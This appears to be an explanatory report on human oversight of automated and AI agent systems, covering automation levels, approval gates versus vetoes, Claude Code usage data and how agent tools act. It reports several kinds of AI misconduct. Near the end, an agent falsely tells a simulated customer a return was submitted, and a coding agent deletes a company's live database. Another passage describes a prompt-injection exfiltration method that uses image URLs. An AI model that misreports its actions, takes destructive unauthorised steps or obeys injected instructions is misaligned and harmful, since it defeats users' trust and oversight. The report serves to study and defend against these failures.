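Griesmer and colleagues also noted that having a person relay advice about a changing system creates a race condition, in which the result depends on which of two events happens first. Suppose YES/MVS recommends sending a large job to an idle printer, and another job starts there while the operator is reading the message. The advice is out of date by the time the operator types the command. Automatic commands make the gap between checking the printer and sending the command much shorter, but they don't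 eliminate the race, because the printer's status can still change just after the program checks it.

Klein found that a trial period in which JESQ only gave advice left gaps in the evidence for deciding which commands to certify. An operator might have ignored a recommendation because it was wrong or because the operator was busy. JESQ could also produce advice faster than anyone could follow it, so old recommendations piled up on the screen beside newer ones about the same device. The speed and volume that made automation worthwhile were therefore hard to test in advisory mode. Klein also tested JESQ on the live system by flooding the queue with jobs and disabling key devices, but hadn't yet collected enough data for a formal evaluation.

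### The General Motors installation

By 1989 General Motors Research was using a system built on YES/MVS's successor. Its computers in Warren, Michigan, produced more than 60,000 console messages a day. *Expert Operator*, by Chekaluk, Finkel and colleagues, reports that staff had first written short programs, each responding to a particular message. These worked for simple problems but not for those that took several steps or depended on the state of the whole installation.

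Expert Operator assigned a mode to each type of problem. In advisory mode it showed the operator recommended commands and, on request, a one-line explanation. In active mode it sent the commands itself. Staff used new rules in advisory mode almost as soon as they wrote them, and full active use began a few months later. By the time of the report, all but the newest rules ran in active mode, and the system ran unattended at weekends.

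Every three minutes, Expert Operator checked a queue that normally emptied almost immediately and removed any job that had been there for more than a minute. It also found and shut down utility jobs that, because of a programming error, resubmitted themselves as fast as they could and threatened to swamp the system. Waiting for approval would have given these jobs more time to multiply, but acting without it meant that a mistake by Expert Operator would cancel somebody's legitimate work.

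In the first version of YES/MVS, each group of rules gathered its own information and sent its own commands, so two groups working on different problems could issue conflicting commands. An operator reading both as advice might notice the conflict, but nobody reads automatic commands before they take effect. The later version gave all the rules a shared record of the system's state and a common method of choosing between solutions. The method ranked solutions by the severity of the problem each addressed, then by how well each was likely to work, and then by how little disruption it would cause.

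Chekaluk and colleagues say the system made the computers more reliable and demanded less of the operators' attention, but they give no measurements and acknowledge that such benefits are hard to measure. Their account is better evidence that staff were willing to hand over control than of how much the company gained.

### Operators who always approve

Industrial plants were also moving toward letting expert systems control equipment directly. At a 3M waste incinerator, an expert system recommended how long to burn each drum and when to shut down for maintenance, and the company expected to let it control some settings directly by the end of 1991. Stanley, who worked for the company that sold the software behind many such systems, predicted that others would follow as people gained confidence in the systems.

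Stanley also described a "grey" area in which operators routinely approved whatever the program recommended. He argued that these programs were already exercising control and that the operator only added a random delay to the loop. Under the definition used here, they were still advisory, like the pump program whose suggestions the nurse always accepts.

Smith notes that long delays between an action and its effect make a process hard to control with the standard rule, because the controller keeps correcting an error that its last command may already have fixed. An operator who approves every command, but sometimes after ten seconds and sometimes after ten minutes, could therefore make control worse without preventing any mistakes.

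In the closed-loop plants that Stanley surveyed, operators could still override the program. At DuPont, they could also record why they rejected its advice, and an engineer reviewed the comments and updated the rules. The next section covers such arrangements.

### Brakes, refusals, trades and rankings

An actuator can be a physical device, but it can also be a bank's records, a stock exchange or the order of posts on a screen. The same test applies to these, but one first has to say which effect is in question.

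| System | Takes effect with no further human act | May still depend on a person |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency brake | The car slows down | Steering around the obstacle |
| Automatic credit refusal | The bank closes the application and notifies the applicant | A review, if the applicant asks for one |
| Automated trade | The order reaches the exchange | Another trader's acceptance of the price |
| Ranked feed | Some posts appear first | Opening, believing or acting on a post |

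Automatic emergency braking is the simplest example. A sensor detects an obstacle, a program determines that a crash is close, and the brakes slow the car. The driver may be able to override the braking, but the car slows even if the driver does nothing. The usual reason for automating such a step, given by NIST, is that people may be unable to act quickly and reliably enough.

A program that automatically refuses credit is a controlling system, like one that blocks payments, even though no money moves. The refusal closes the application, and the applicant has to appeal or apply elsewhere. If an employee has to confirm each refusal, the program is advisory, although EU law may still treat its score as a decision, as in the SCHUFA case.

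An automated trade can need another person's agreement. A program that offers shares at a fixed price may wait hours for someone to buy them. But the buyer isn't reviewing the offer on behalf of the program's owner, who is committed as soon as anyone accepts. The program therefore controls what its owner offers to the market, whether the buyer is a person or another program. The owner may have time to cancel the offer before anyone accepts it, but buying the shares back after a sale could cost more than the sale brought in.

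The ranked feed is harder to classify. Nobody at the company approves the order of posts for each reader, so the program controls what appears on the screen. The reader still decides whether to buy a product or believe a rumour, so one could argue that the ranking is only advice about what to look at. That seems right for the first few posts, which the reader can see and skip, but less convincing for the post in 400th place, because a reader who never sees a post can't reject it.

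A feed can also form a loop of its own if the program measures how long people read and reorders the posts to keep them reading longer. In Smith's terms, the program adjusts the manipulated variable, the order of the posts, to steer the controlled variable, reading time. The reader corresponds to the patient whose blood pressure the pump regulates, and no one fills the nurse's role unless someone at the company is watching.

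## Where a person can stand between output and action

When a controlling system changes something by default, people may still be able to intervene. A nurse might have thirty seconds to cancel a pump command, or might learn about it from a log the next morning. Engineers have graded such arrangements since the 1970s, at first by how much of the work the computer does. A more recent approach grades them by what would happen if the person were absent.

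### Ten levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people could work through remotely operated underwater vehicles. They described ten ways to divide the work between a person and a computer, at a time when the popular view was that a system was either automated or not. Their table ran to three pages, and later writers mostly use a shorter version from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000), by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens.

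| Level | What the computer does | Example with the infusion pump |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The nurse reads the flow and sets the rate |
| 2 | Offers all the options | The screen lists every rate the pump allows |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen shows three suitable rates |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The screen recommends 8 ml an hour |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The rate changes when the nurse presses "yes" |
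| 6 | Gives the person limited time to veto, then acts | The rate changes after 30 seconds unless the nurse cancels |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The rate changes and the nurse gets a message |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The rate changes and the nurse can look it up |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if the computer selects the event for reporting | The nurse hears only about changes that the program rates as large |
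| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person | The rate changes and the pump accepts no input from the nurse |

Sheridan and Verplank never meant their scale to guide designers in choosing a level, though critics complained that it didn't. A more serious problem is that a single number can't describe a program that does all the monitoring but takes no action.

### One system across four stages

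Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens split the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. Suppose the pump program raises an alarm and also recommends a new rate:

| Stage | What the program does | What the nurse does | Automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Reads the flow every few seconds | Looks at the patient now and then | High |
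| Analysing it | Works out that the pump is running 15% too fast | Considers other explanations | High |
| Choosing an action | Recommends one new rate | Accepts it or picks another | Medium |
| Acting | Nothing | Sets the pump | None |

This program is at level 4 on the ten-level scale because it suggests one option. The profile also shows that the nurse no longer reads the flow herself, so if the sensor fails she may have nothing to check the recommendation against. If the program set the pump itself, only the last two rows would change. Epic's sepsis programs have high automation in the first two stages and almost none in the others.

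A profile describes a design, and people don't always behave as the design assumes. Human factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning agree with another researcher, Kaber, that such models may not describe what operators do in complex systems. When they don't, the models' predictions can fail to match what happens in real plants.

### Why levels 5 and 6 differ in kind

Levels 5 and 6 are neighbours on the scale, and each step up the scale looks like a little more automation. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) argue that the step from 5 to 6 changes the person's role altogether. They define two roles by cause and effect:

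- A person is *constitutive* if the process can't produce an effective output without that person's contribution.
- A person is *corrective* if the process produces its output by default, but that person can step in to prevent, change or override it, or to stop the process itself.

Suppose a colleague calls the nurse away just as the program proposes a new rate. At level 5 the pump keeps its old rate until she returns, but at level 6 the rate changes 30 seconds later. The step from level 4 to level 5 matters much less, because it only saves her from setting the pump by hand.

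Baum and Laux compare the constitutive person to a gate and the corrective person to a switch. The first corresponds to the approval gate and the second to the veto, although a constitutive person may do much more than approve. For example, a judge who sees a computer's estimate of whether a defendant will reoffend still has to choose the sentence, and there is no sentence until the judge does.

The definitions don't depend on how much thought a person gives a decision, so a nurse who approves every rate without looking is still constitutive. A nurse who closely watches an automatic pump change the rate and chooses not to intervene has no causal effect on that change, though her watching still has value because she would have stopped a bad one.

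The two roles can feel alike when a person intervenes. A nurse who cancels a command is necessary to that result, just as an approver is necessary to every result, but the commands she doesn't cancel go ahead without her.

### Correcting at the time, afterwards or in advance

Baum and Laux distinguish three timings of correction. *Synchronous* correction comes before an output takes effect, as when a nurse watching a screen cancels a command. It doesn't have to be fast. If the hospital held every rate change for an hour so that a pharmacist could cancel the bad ones, the correction would still be synchronous.

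*Asynchronous* correction happens after the output has taken effect. A pharmacist who reads the previous week's log on Monday can't undo Thursday's overdose, but can have someone adjust the program to prevent another.

*Anticipatory* correction means setting limits before the system acts, such as a maximum rate for each drug. Any design choice limits what a system will do later, so Baum and Laux narrow the category with two conditions. The limit must apply to a system's use in a specific setting, and people must be able to revise it after seeing how the system behaves.

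Of the three, only synchronous correction lets a person change the output in front of them. Baum and Laux still expect anticipatory correction to remain workable for agents that act too fast, or too often, for anyone to follow. That seems plausible for dangers that people can describe beforehand. However, a maximum rate doesn't protect a patient who is getting too little of the drug, so someone has to think of a minimum as well.

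### A car with several answers

A self-driving car can put the same driver in several of these positions. In Baum and Laux's example, the car needs the driver's confirmation before it changes lanes, so the driver is a gate. The car picks a route around traffic by itself, but the driver can override the choice, which is a veto. Emergency braking happens too quickly for the driver to veto, but if the driver can adjust how readily the brakes respond, that is a correction in advance.

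The driver is again a gate for the destination, because the car can't set or change it alone. A manufacturer could therefore truthfully say that no trip happens without a human decision, but a buyer would learn nothing about the brakes from that.

The driver also has to notice when the car malfunctions, and Baum and Laux think that combining these jobs causes trouble. They see *human oversight*, which Article 14 of the AI Act requires for high-risk systems, as always a corrective role. In their view, an overseer must be prepared for the job and able to intervene in ways that substantially reduce risks, so someone who approves everything without judgement isn't an overseer. They argue that a well-run veto may protect people better than a perfunctory gate, even though such a gate could satisfy the wording of Article 22 of the GDPR.

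The claim that oversight is always corrective is harder to accept. A nurse who checks every proposed rate and refuses the dangerous ones seems to be overseeing the pump, even though it can't act without her. Baum and Laux would reply that she holds two roles at once. They warn that a person who keeps a process running may lack the distance to judge it or have a conflict of interest.

One remedy is to add people from outside the process. Gaube and colleagues describe three layers of oversight. A radiologist might correct one AI-written report, a developer might look for a decline in accuracy over thousands of reports, and a compliance officer might order retraining. They add that an overseer needs the understanding to see that something is wrong and the power to change it. If staff lack that power, a hospital may hold them responsible for harm they could not prevent.

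Even an outside observer may not have an independent view. Baum and Laux describe a doctor who supervises an early-warning program in intensive care and whose judgment of danger, after long use, has come to resemble the program's. The doctor can still override the program but is less likely to notice the kinds of patient it misses. A doctor who examined patients without the program would be a better check, even though both doctors would have the same position on the output path.

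### Five roles for the user of an agent

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) applies a similar idea to language-model agents. It defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. Developers can choose the level of autonomy separately from how capable the agent is.

To show this, Feng and colleagues imagine the same agent, with the same tools, receiving the same request at five levels. The user asks how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT's release in 2022. The last column below describes each level in terms of gates and vetoes, which Feng and colleagues don't use.

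| User's role | What the user does in the example | Gate or veto |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Plans and does the research, calling on the agent for searches, summaries or code | Gate: the agent acts only when the user asks or approves |
| Collaborator | Edits the plan, does some tasks, and can take over the agent's tasks | Constitutive for the user's own tasks, veto over the agent's |
| Consultant | Comments on the plan and the findings, and can pause the agent | Mostly a veto |
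| Approver | Provides passwords and signs off consequential actions | Gate for those actions only |
| Observer | Reads activity logs and can switch the agent off | Veto over the whole run, but not over single actions |

The two classifications match least well for the approver. On the ten-level scale, a computer that needs approval is at level 5, in the middle. In Feng and colleagues' scheme, the approver's agent is the second most autonomous kind, because it asks the user only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential, so most of its actions need no approval. A user who has to approve every action is closer to an operator in that scheme.

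The approver can list in advance which actions need approval (an anticipatory correction). Otherwise the agent has to work out which actions are consequential, which Feng and colleagues treat as an open problem. If the agent misjudges a consequential action as trivial, the approver is never asked to approve it.

The consultant role also doesn't specify whether the agent must wait for the user's answer. Suppose the agent asks which studies it should read more closely. The user is a gate if the agent waits for a reply, but only has a chance to correct it if the agent carries on after a minute of silence. The "user" may also be another AI system, since Feng and colleagues count whoever made the original request. An agent could then wait for approval at every step without any person being involved.

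Feng and colleagues would like outside bodies to issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent operates. A developer would have to renew the certificate after a change such as adding a tool, which might affect when the agent asks for approval. To find the level, testers would first run the agent on a set of tasks with no help from a user. If it failed too many, they would add approvals, then advice, and so on until it passed.

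This test should detect a gate, because an agent that waits for approval will get stuck when nobody answers. It is much less suited to detecting a veto, because if nobody intervened during the test, an agent whose user can stop it at any moment would get the same score as one whose user can't.

A certificate also wouldn't show how carefully the user approves the agent's actions. Feng and colleagues consider the risks similar for an agent that can earn money by itself and one that needs a simple approval to do so, even though the two agents are at different levels.

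### Being informed and being in control

Baum and Laux keep the usual phrases "human in the loop" and "human on the loop" as labels for constitutive and corrective people. Wilson and colleagues object to the metaphor because it has two meanings. Someone who keeps a friend "in the loop" passes on news and doesn't normally expect the friend to act on it. In a control loop, information leads to a command that changes what the sensor measures next. A company could therefore say "human in the loop" about an employee who only receives notifications, and its customers could imagine someone controlling the system.

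Wilson and colleagues also argue that most decision systems contain no loop. A bank's program, for example, takes in data from many sources and produces a refusal, which doesn't normally flow back to those sources. They accept the word "loop" for remotely operated machines, where a person can be part of the path from sensor to actuator, and for training in which people's feedback repeatedly improves a model. But that feedback serves to teach the model, and it doesn't mean anyone oversees the finished product.

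The causal definitions clearly distinguish information from control. An employee who gets every notification but can't change anything, now or later, is neither constitutive nor corrective, whatever the company calls the arrangement.

In their objection, Wilson and colleagues ask what the people involved can see, when they can intervene, and whether intervening has a meaningful effect. The three timings help with the second question but less with the other two. A person counts as corrective as long as some possible intervention would change the output. A nurse might meet this weak requirement even if her cancel button is three floors away and she would almost never reach it in time.

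Baum and Laux accept this limit. Their categories describe where a person stands. They say that judging whether the person is effective requires further standards, which are hard to set when nobody knows what counts as "safe enough".

### How many harmful actions get through

The number of harmful actions a reviewer stops depends heavily on the reviewer's attention. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent attempts 1,000 actions, 10 of them harmful, and that a reviewer who looks at a harmful action recognises it 60% of the time. If every action has to pass a gate and the reviewer looks at all of them, the reviewer stops 6 harmful actions and lets 4 through.

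Now suppose the actions go ahead by default, and the reviewer watches a random fifth of them and has time to veto any of them. On average the reviewer will see 2 of the harmful actions and stop 1.2, so 8.8 get through.

If *H* is the number of harmful actions, *w* the share of them the reviewer looks at and *d* the share of those the reviewer recognises, then:

harmful actions that get through = *H* × (1 − *w* × *d*)

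The formula is the same for a gate and a timely veto. The gate did better in this example only because the reviewer looked at everything. A gate can't guarantee that, because it makes the agent wait for an answer but doesn't stop the reviewer from answering without reading the request. If tiredness or automation bias cut the reviewer's recognition rate from 60% to 12%, the gate would also let 8.8 harmful actions through after 1,000 interruptions.

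A veto works better when the reviewer knows where to look. If a filter picked out 200 actions that included 8 of the 10 harmful ones, the reviewer would on average stop 4.8 harmful actions and let 5.2 through, with a fifth of the work of a full review.

But a veto also has to arrive in time. If half of those vetoes came too late, 7.6 harmful actions would get through instead of 5.2. Gating the same 200 actions would avoid this problem, because each action would wait for the reviewer's decision, however long it took. It would also delay the harmless actions in that group.

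### What users of coding agents do

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software, asks for approval by default before it runs a command or modifies a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of these requests. The company warns of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic has separately put average use of Claude Code at 20 hours a week, which is long enough for such fatigue to develop.

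Like the nurse's 400 acceptances, the 93% figure doesn't show whether users are paying attention, since most requests may be harmless. The refusals don't show it either, because users can refuse a harmless action when they have changed their minds or prefer another approach.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how supervision changes with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with about ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work before the agent stops.

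Anthropic interprets this as users switching from approving each action to watching for problems, which in this report's terms replaces a gate with a veto. The Decoder, a technology news site, described it less favourably, reporting that experienced users grant the AI more freedom but don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit the data, since the interruption rate nearly doubled but about 91% of turns still ran without an interruption.

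The increase may not mean experienced users pay closer attention. Users who approve every action can correct the agent by refusing a request, but those who have turned approvals off have to interrupt it, so the same corrections could be counted as interruptions instead of refusals. Anthropic mentions other possible causes, including harder tasks and default settings that push beginners towards approvals.

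The reasons for interrupting don't suggest that users were mostly watching for danger, either. In 32% of interruptions, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had received enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves.

A user's chance to veto an action also depends on how long the agent works. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which gives a user little time to read what is happening. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Someone supervising one of those turns has plenty of time to intervene but may well have gone to do something else.

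Correcting actions afterward may be good enough for much of this work. Anthropic also examined nearly a million tool calls by agents that other companies had built on its models, and only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on highly complex ones, which Anthropic says is partly because approving each step becomes harder as the number of steps grows.

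Anthropic also reports that 73% of the calls appeared to have a human in the loop "in some way". Wilson and colleagues complain about this kind of vagueness. The figure doesn't separate calls where a person approved the action from calls where a person was involved more loosely. The true share is also probably lower, because Claude classified the calls and manual checks found that it sometimes marked human involvement where there was none.

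Sometimes the agent pauses on its own. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. In about 35% of its pauses it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval or confirmation. Each pause makes the next action depend on the user again, but the model pauses only when it detects that it should ask. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moments.

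From these findings, Anthropic argues that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company sells the agent and would benefit from fewer interruptions, but its data suggest that many users abandon step-by-step approval once they are used to the product. The data don't show which method stops more harm, because Anthropic measured how often people approved actions and interrupted the agent, but not how many harmful actions they looked at or how many of those they recognised.

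## How tools turn text into action

A language model only produces text. The software around it shows some of that text to the user and treats other parts as requests to run a tool, so a payment and a reply both start as text. For example, when Claude Code asks a user to approve a command, the model has already written the command, but the software has not run it yet.

### Messages, channels and recipients

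OpenAI publishes the message format that it used to train gpt-oss, a family of models that anyone can download. Every message has a header and some content. The header gives the role of the sender, which can be the system, the developer, the user, the assistant (meaning the model) or a tool. Messages from the model also have one of three *channels*:

- *Final* is for text that the user should see.
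- *Analysis* is for the model's reasoning. OpenAI advises developers not to show this to users, because it hasn't trained the reasoning to the same safety standards as the replies.
- *Commentary* is mostly for requests to tools, though the model may also use it to tell the user what it is about to do.

A request to a tool also names a recipient in its header. If a user asks about the weather in San Francisco, the model can write a message addressed to a weather function, with the city's name in a format that programs can read. The message ends with a marker that means "call this function". The software then stops generating text, runs the function and adds the result to the conversation as a message from the tool. It runs the model again on the updated conversation, and the model either replies to the user or makes another request.

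A message's recipient is a better guide to its effects than its channel. Requests to OpenAI's built-in web browser and Python tools normally go on the analysis channel, so a developer who looked for tool requests only on the commentary channel would miss them.

The software also has to check what the model writes. OpenAI warns that a model may not follow an output format described in its instructions, so developers have to enforce the format themselves.

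### A refund, step by step

Suppose a customer returns a lamp to an online shop and asks for a refund. The lamp cost $60 in an order worth $200, and a voucher took $20 off the total. An agent using OpenAI's format could produce these messages:

| Step | Recipient | Channel | Content | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | Order database | Commentary | The order number | Nothing in the shop's records |
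| Calculation | Python tool | Analysis | 60 − 20 × 60/200 | Nothing outside the tool |
| Question | Customer | Final | An offer to refund $54 to the customer's card | Nothing until the customer answers |
| Payment | Payment tool | Commentary | The order, the card and the amount | $54 leaves the shop's account |
| Reply | Customer | Final | Confirmation of the refund | The customer expects the money |

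The lookup returns the prices, the voucher and the card that the customer used. The lamp made up 30% of the order, so 30% of the voucher, or $6, comes off its price.

*τ-bench* (2024) tests models acting as customer service agents. Its policy for an imaginary shop requires the agent to list the details and get an explicit "yes" from the customer before changing an order. This approval gate is part of the model's instructions, so it works only if the model follows them.

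A check in the software can enforce a rule even when the model doesn't follow it. *LedgerAgent* (2026) describes a task in which a customer wanted to return a $989.70 tablet and get the money on a Mastercard. The agent offered this and the customer agreed, but the customer had paid with a gift card, and the shop allowed refunds only to the original payment method or to a gift card already on file. The software compared the proposed refund with the order, blocked it and sent the reason back to the model, which could then correct the request.

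A tool's design can also rule out some mistakes. In the lamp example, the model passes an amount to the payment tool, so if it miscalculates, the payment is wrong. In a similar trace in *LifeMem* (2026), the return tool accepts an order number, item numbers and a payment method, but no amount. The model could still choose the wrong item, but it couldn't enter the wrong amount.

A reply that describes an action doesn't prove that the action happened. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports a test in which the model Kimi-K2.6 repeatedly told a simulated customer that it had submitted a return. The log contained only account and order lookups, so a real customer would have waited for a refund that wasn't coming. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) therefore checks not only the reply but also, depending on the task, which tools the agent called, in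 what order and with what arguments, and whether the shop's records ended up in the right state.

### Classifying tools by effect and reach

In *How are AI agents used?* (2026), Merlin Stein of the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford classifies tools by what they do and how broad a setting they work in. *Perception* tools read data, *reasoning* tools analyse it, and *action* tools directly change something outside the model. A *narrow* tool works in a limited setting, such as one company's service, while a *general* tool works in an open-ended one, such as the whole web.

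| | Perception | Reasoning | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Searching for tickets on Ticketmaster | Working through biomedical research questions | Sending cryptocurrency through Coinbase |
| General | Searching the internet | Checking any website for accessibility | Operating a computer with mouse clicks |

A system can have an action tool without being controlling. If the shop's software held every refund until an employee approved it, the agent would have the same payment tool but only an advisory role in refunds.

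The division by effect comes from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST. NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium* (2025) followed a workshop where about 140 experts suggested seven ways to classify tools but didn't settle on one. The document develops two of them. The classification by function puts searches and sensors under perception; planning, calculation and memory under reasoning; and tasks such as running code, moving a robotic arm, making phone calls and working with other agents under action.

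The action group also includes logging in, because a login gives the agent access it didn't have before, even if it changes none of the data behind it. *CRM-Agent-Bench* likewise marks its tool for authenticating customers as a write tool rather than a read tool.

NIST's other classification combines what a tool has permission to change with whether the agent works in a trusted environment:

| | Read only | Limited changes | Broad changes |
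|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted environment | Retrieving documents from a chosen collection | Using one application | A coding agent in a trusted code repository |
| Untrusted environment | Research on the open web | Using a browser | Using a whole computer |

Stein's scheme would classify both browser use and computer use as general action tools. NIST separates them because a browser usually limits what an agent can change. NIST also distinguishes a coding agent that reads only its company's own code from one that reads whatever strangers have posted online, even if both use the same tools. But NIST's grid leaves out reasoning tools, because it covers only reading and changing things outside the model.

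### What 177,436 public tools are for

Stein used these classes to measure which tools people publish and install. The data come from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI systems to tools. A developer publishes an MCP *server*, a small program that offers one or more tools, and anyone can connect an agent to it.

Stein searched the code-sharing site GitHub and the registry Smithery for servers created between November 2024 and February 2026. Filtering out documentation and unrelated code left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified the tools. Fourteen experts then labelled 100 tools each and agreed with the model's choice between perception, reasoning and action 81% of the time, and with its choice between narrow and general 72% of the time.

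Action tools' share of use, estimated from downloads, rose from 27% to 65% over those 16 months. Among tools from registered companies, the share rose from 21% to 71%. Software development and other IT work accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of downloads.

Action tools are still only 36% of published tools, so the rise in their use reflects which tools people install. Much of that rise came from general tools that operate a browser or a computer, such as Microsoft's Playwright server. General tools make up 14% of published tools but 45% of downloads.

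Most action tools support work with moderate stakes, such as administering computer systems. Finance is an exception, and the number of servers that can make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

However, people may download a server that their agents never use. Stein also counts each download as one use of every tool on the server. If a server offers four tools that edit files and one that searches them, each download adds four action uses and one perception use, even if the agent only searches. The 65% is therefore a better measure of what installed tools could do than of what agents did with them.

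The download figures cover only 3,854 of the servers and leave out those that people use remotely without installing anything. Stein cautions that the downloads may mostly show what developers are trying out. Anthropic sampled nearly a million actual tool calls, and almost half were for software engineering. That share is well below 90%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because Anthropic counted calls to its own models, while Stein counted installations for use with any company's models.

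Counting the tools in public registries may become less useful if agents start writing tools whenever they need them, because many tools will never appear in a registry. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 62% of new servers in February 2026, up from 6% in January 2025.

### Permissions and reversibility

Adding a calendar entry and sending cryptocurrency are both narrow actions, but a mistaken cryptocurrency transfer is much harder to correct. The experts at NIST's workshop suggested also asking whether people can reverse an action, and Stein proposes that future studies do so.

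What a tool can do also depends on its permissions. A payment tool might be able to refund only the order under discussion, or it might have access to the shop's whole bank account. Security engineers recommend *least privilege*, which means giving a program only the access its task requires. A US government notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists this among the measures organisations have begun to use for agents.

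Adding both properties separates the tools in the refund example more clearly:

| Tool | Effect | Reach | Permission | Can someone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order lookup | Perception | Narrow | Read this customer's orders | The records don't change |
| Calculator | Reasoning | Narrow | None | Nothing outside changes |
| Refund | Action | Narrow | Pay back up to the price of the order | Perhaps, if the bank or the customer returns the money |
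| Command line | Depends on the command | General | Whatever the passwords and keys on the computer allow | Depends on the command |

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets developers label a tool to show whether it is read-only, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it deals with the outside world (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A program can use these labels to decide when to show a permission prompt. If a tool has no labels, the default is that it can make destructive changes, that repeating a call is unsafe, and that it deals with the outside world.

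"Destructive" doesn't mean "irreversible". The standard contrasts destructive changes with additive ones. Emailing a customer is additive, but the sender can't undo it once the customer has read the email. Deleting a file is destructive even if the user can restore it from a recycle bin for a month.

The labels are also only hints. A malicious server can label a tool read-only even though it deletes files. Model Context Protocol therefore advises developers who need a guarantee to rely on network controls or a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach.

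### Searches that disclose private data

A web search is a perception tool in both classifications, but it also sends the query, including any private information in it, to the search company.

In *MosaicLeaks*, Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They built 1,001 research tasks, most of which required an agent to combine a company's private documents with web pages. Another model then saw only the web queries and tried to work out private facts from them. In one example, an agent searches twice for the growth of a retailer's online traffic in 2020, then searches for something else involving the figure 15%. None of the queries states the growth rate, but together they suggest it was 15%.

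With Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, the queries gave away at least part of a private fact in 34.0% of tasks. Telling the model to avoid leaks only reduced this to 25.5%. Training it to do better research made the problem worse:

| Training | Tasks fully solved | Tasks with a leak |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 48.7% | 34.0% |
| Rewards for research success | 59.3% | 51.8% |
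| Rewards for success and penalties for leaks | 58.1% | 6.5% |

The model trained with penalties still searched the web more than the original did, but it named the company in 16.8% of its queries instead of 42.9%. So reducing leaks didn't require giving up the search tool. Gurung and colleagues designed the tasks to encourage leaks and let the observer see every query in order, so leaks may be rarer in ordinary use. The documents were also synthetic, and the trained models had at most 7 billion parameters.

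It is better to treat a search query as an output with its own recipient than to rename search an action tool, which would be misleading because most searches change nothing that anyone cares about. The search company receives the query first, without any further human act, and nobody can take the disclosure back. The agent therefore has a controlling role in that disclosure, even if it gives its user only a report.

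### Links and images that load automatically

A reply can also disclose data without any tool call. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a web address can carry information as well as a destination. An attacker might use *prompt injection*, which means putting instructions for a model in text that it reads as data. For example, instructions on a web page might trick the model into writing an image address that points to the attacker's server and ends with the user's email address. When the chat program loads the image to display the reply, it sends the whole address to that server, which records it.

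In OpenAI's message format, such a reply could sit on the final channel, addressed to the user, so a log of tool calls wouldn't show the leak. But the chat program also makes a request of its own when it displays the text, so it counts as a recipient too. The same can happen in a workplace chat. *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* (Willison, 2024) pointed out that Slack and Discord generated previews by fetching the links people pasted. A chatbot that posted a link there could therefore leak data before anyone clicked it.

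Before an agent loads a web address, OpenAI's safeguard looks for that exact address in an index of public web pages. The index is compiled without access to anyone's conversations, so an address in it probably contains no private data, and the software loads it automatically. If the address isn't in the index, the software warns the user or tells the agent to try another site. A list of trusted sites would be weaker, because many trusted sites can redirect a visitor elsewhere. OpenAI also applies the safeguard to the searches and page visits of its research agent.

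Some tools are more dangerous together than apart. Model Context Protocol cites Willison's "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. A web search tool supplies the last two by itself. An agent that can read a company's files and search the web has all three, even though each tool may be labeled read-only.

### Tools that run code

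A tool that runs code can do the work of almost any other tool. In the refund example, the Python tool serves as a calculator. NIST lists calculators under reasoning but running code under action, so the tool belongs under reasoning by its use and under action by its type. With an internet connection and the right password, the same tool could look up the order, send the payment and email the customer.

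The tool's name doesn't show which of these it can do. OpenAI's standard description of the tool, given to the model, lists internet access as "UNKNOWN" and dependent on the computers that run the tool. Classifying the tool requires checking its sandbox and the passwords and keys it can reach.

This also weakens controls that work one tool at a time. If a shop removes its agent's payment tool but lets the agent run code on a computer that stores the shop's payment key, the agent can still make payments by sending requests directly to the payment service. Stein notes that a tool for sending cryptocurrency has a clear purpose and clear risks, but a person may need to review each use of a general tool, which becomes a lot of work as such tools spread.

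### The deletion of PocketOS's database

On 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* (2026) reports that the agent was Cursor, a coding product running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. While working on a test version of the software, it had a problem with a login credential. It tried to fix this by deleting storage at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider, but the storage belonged to the live service. The deletion took nine seconds. Rental firms lost reservations, and some couldn't find the records of customers who had come to collect a car.

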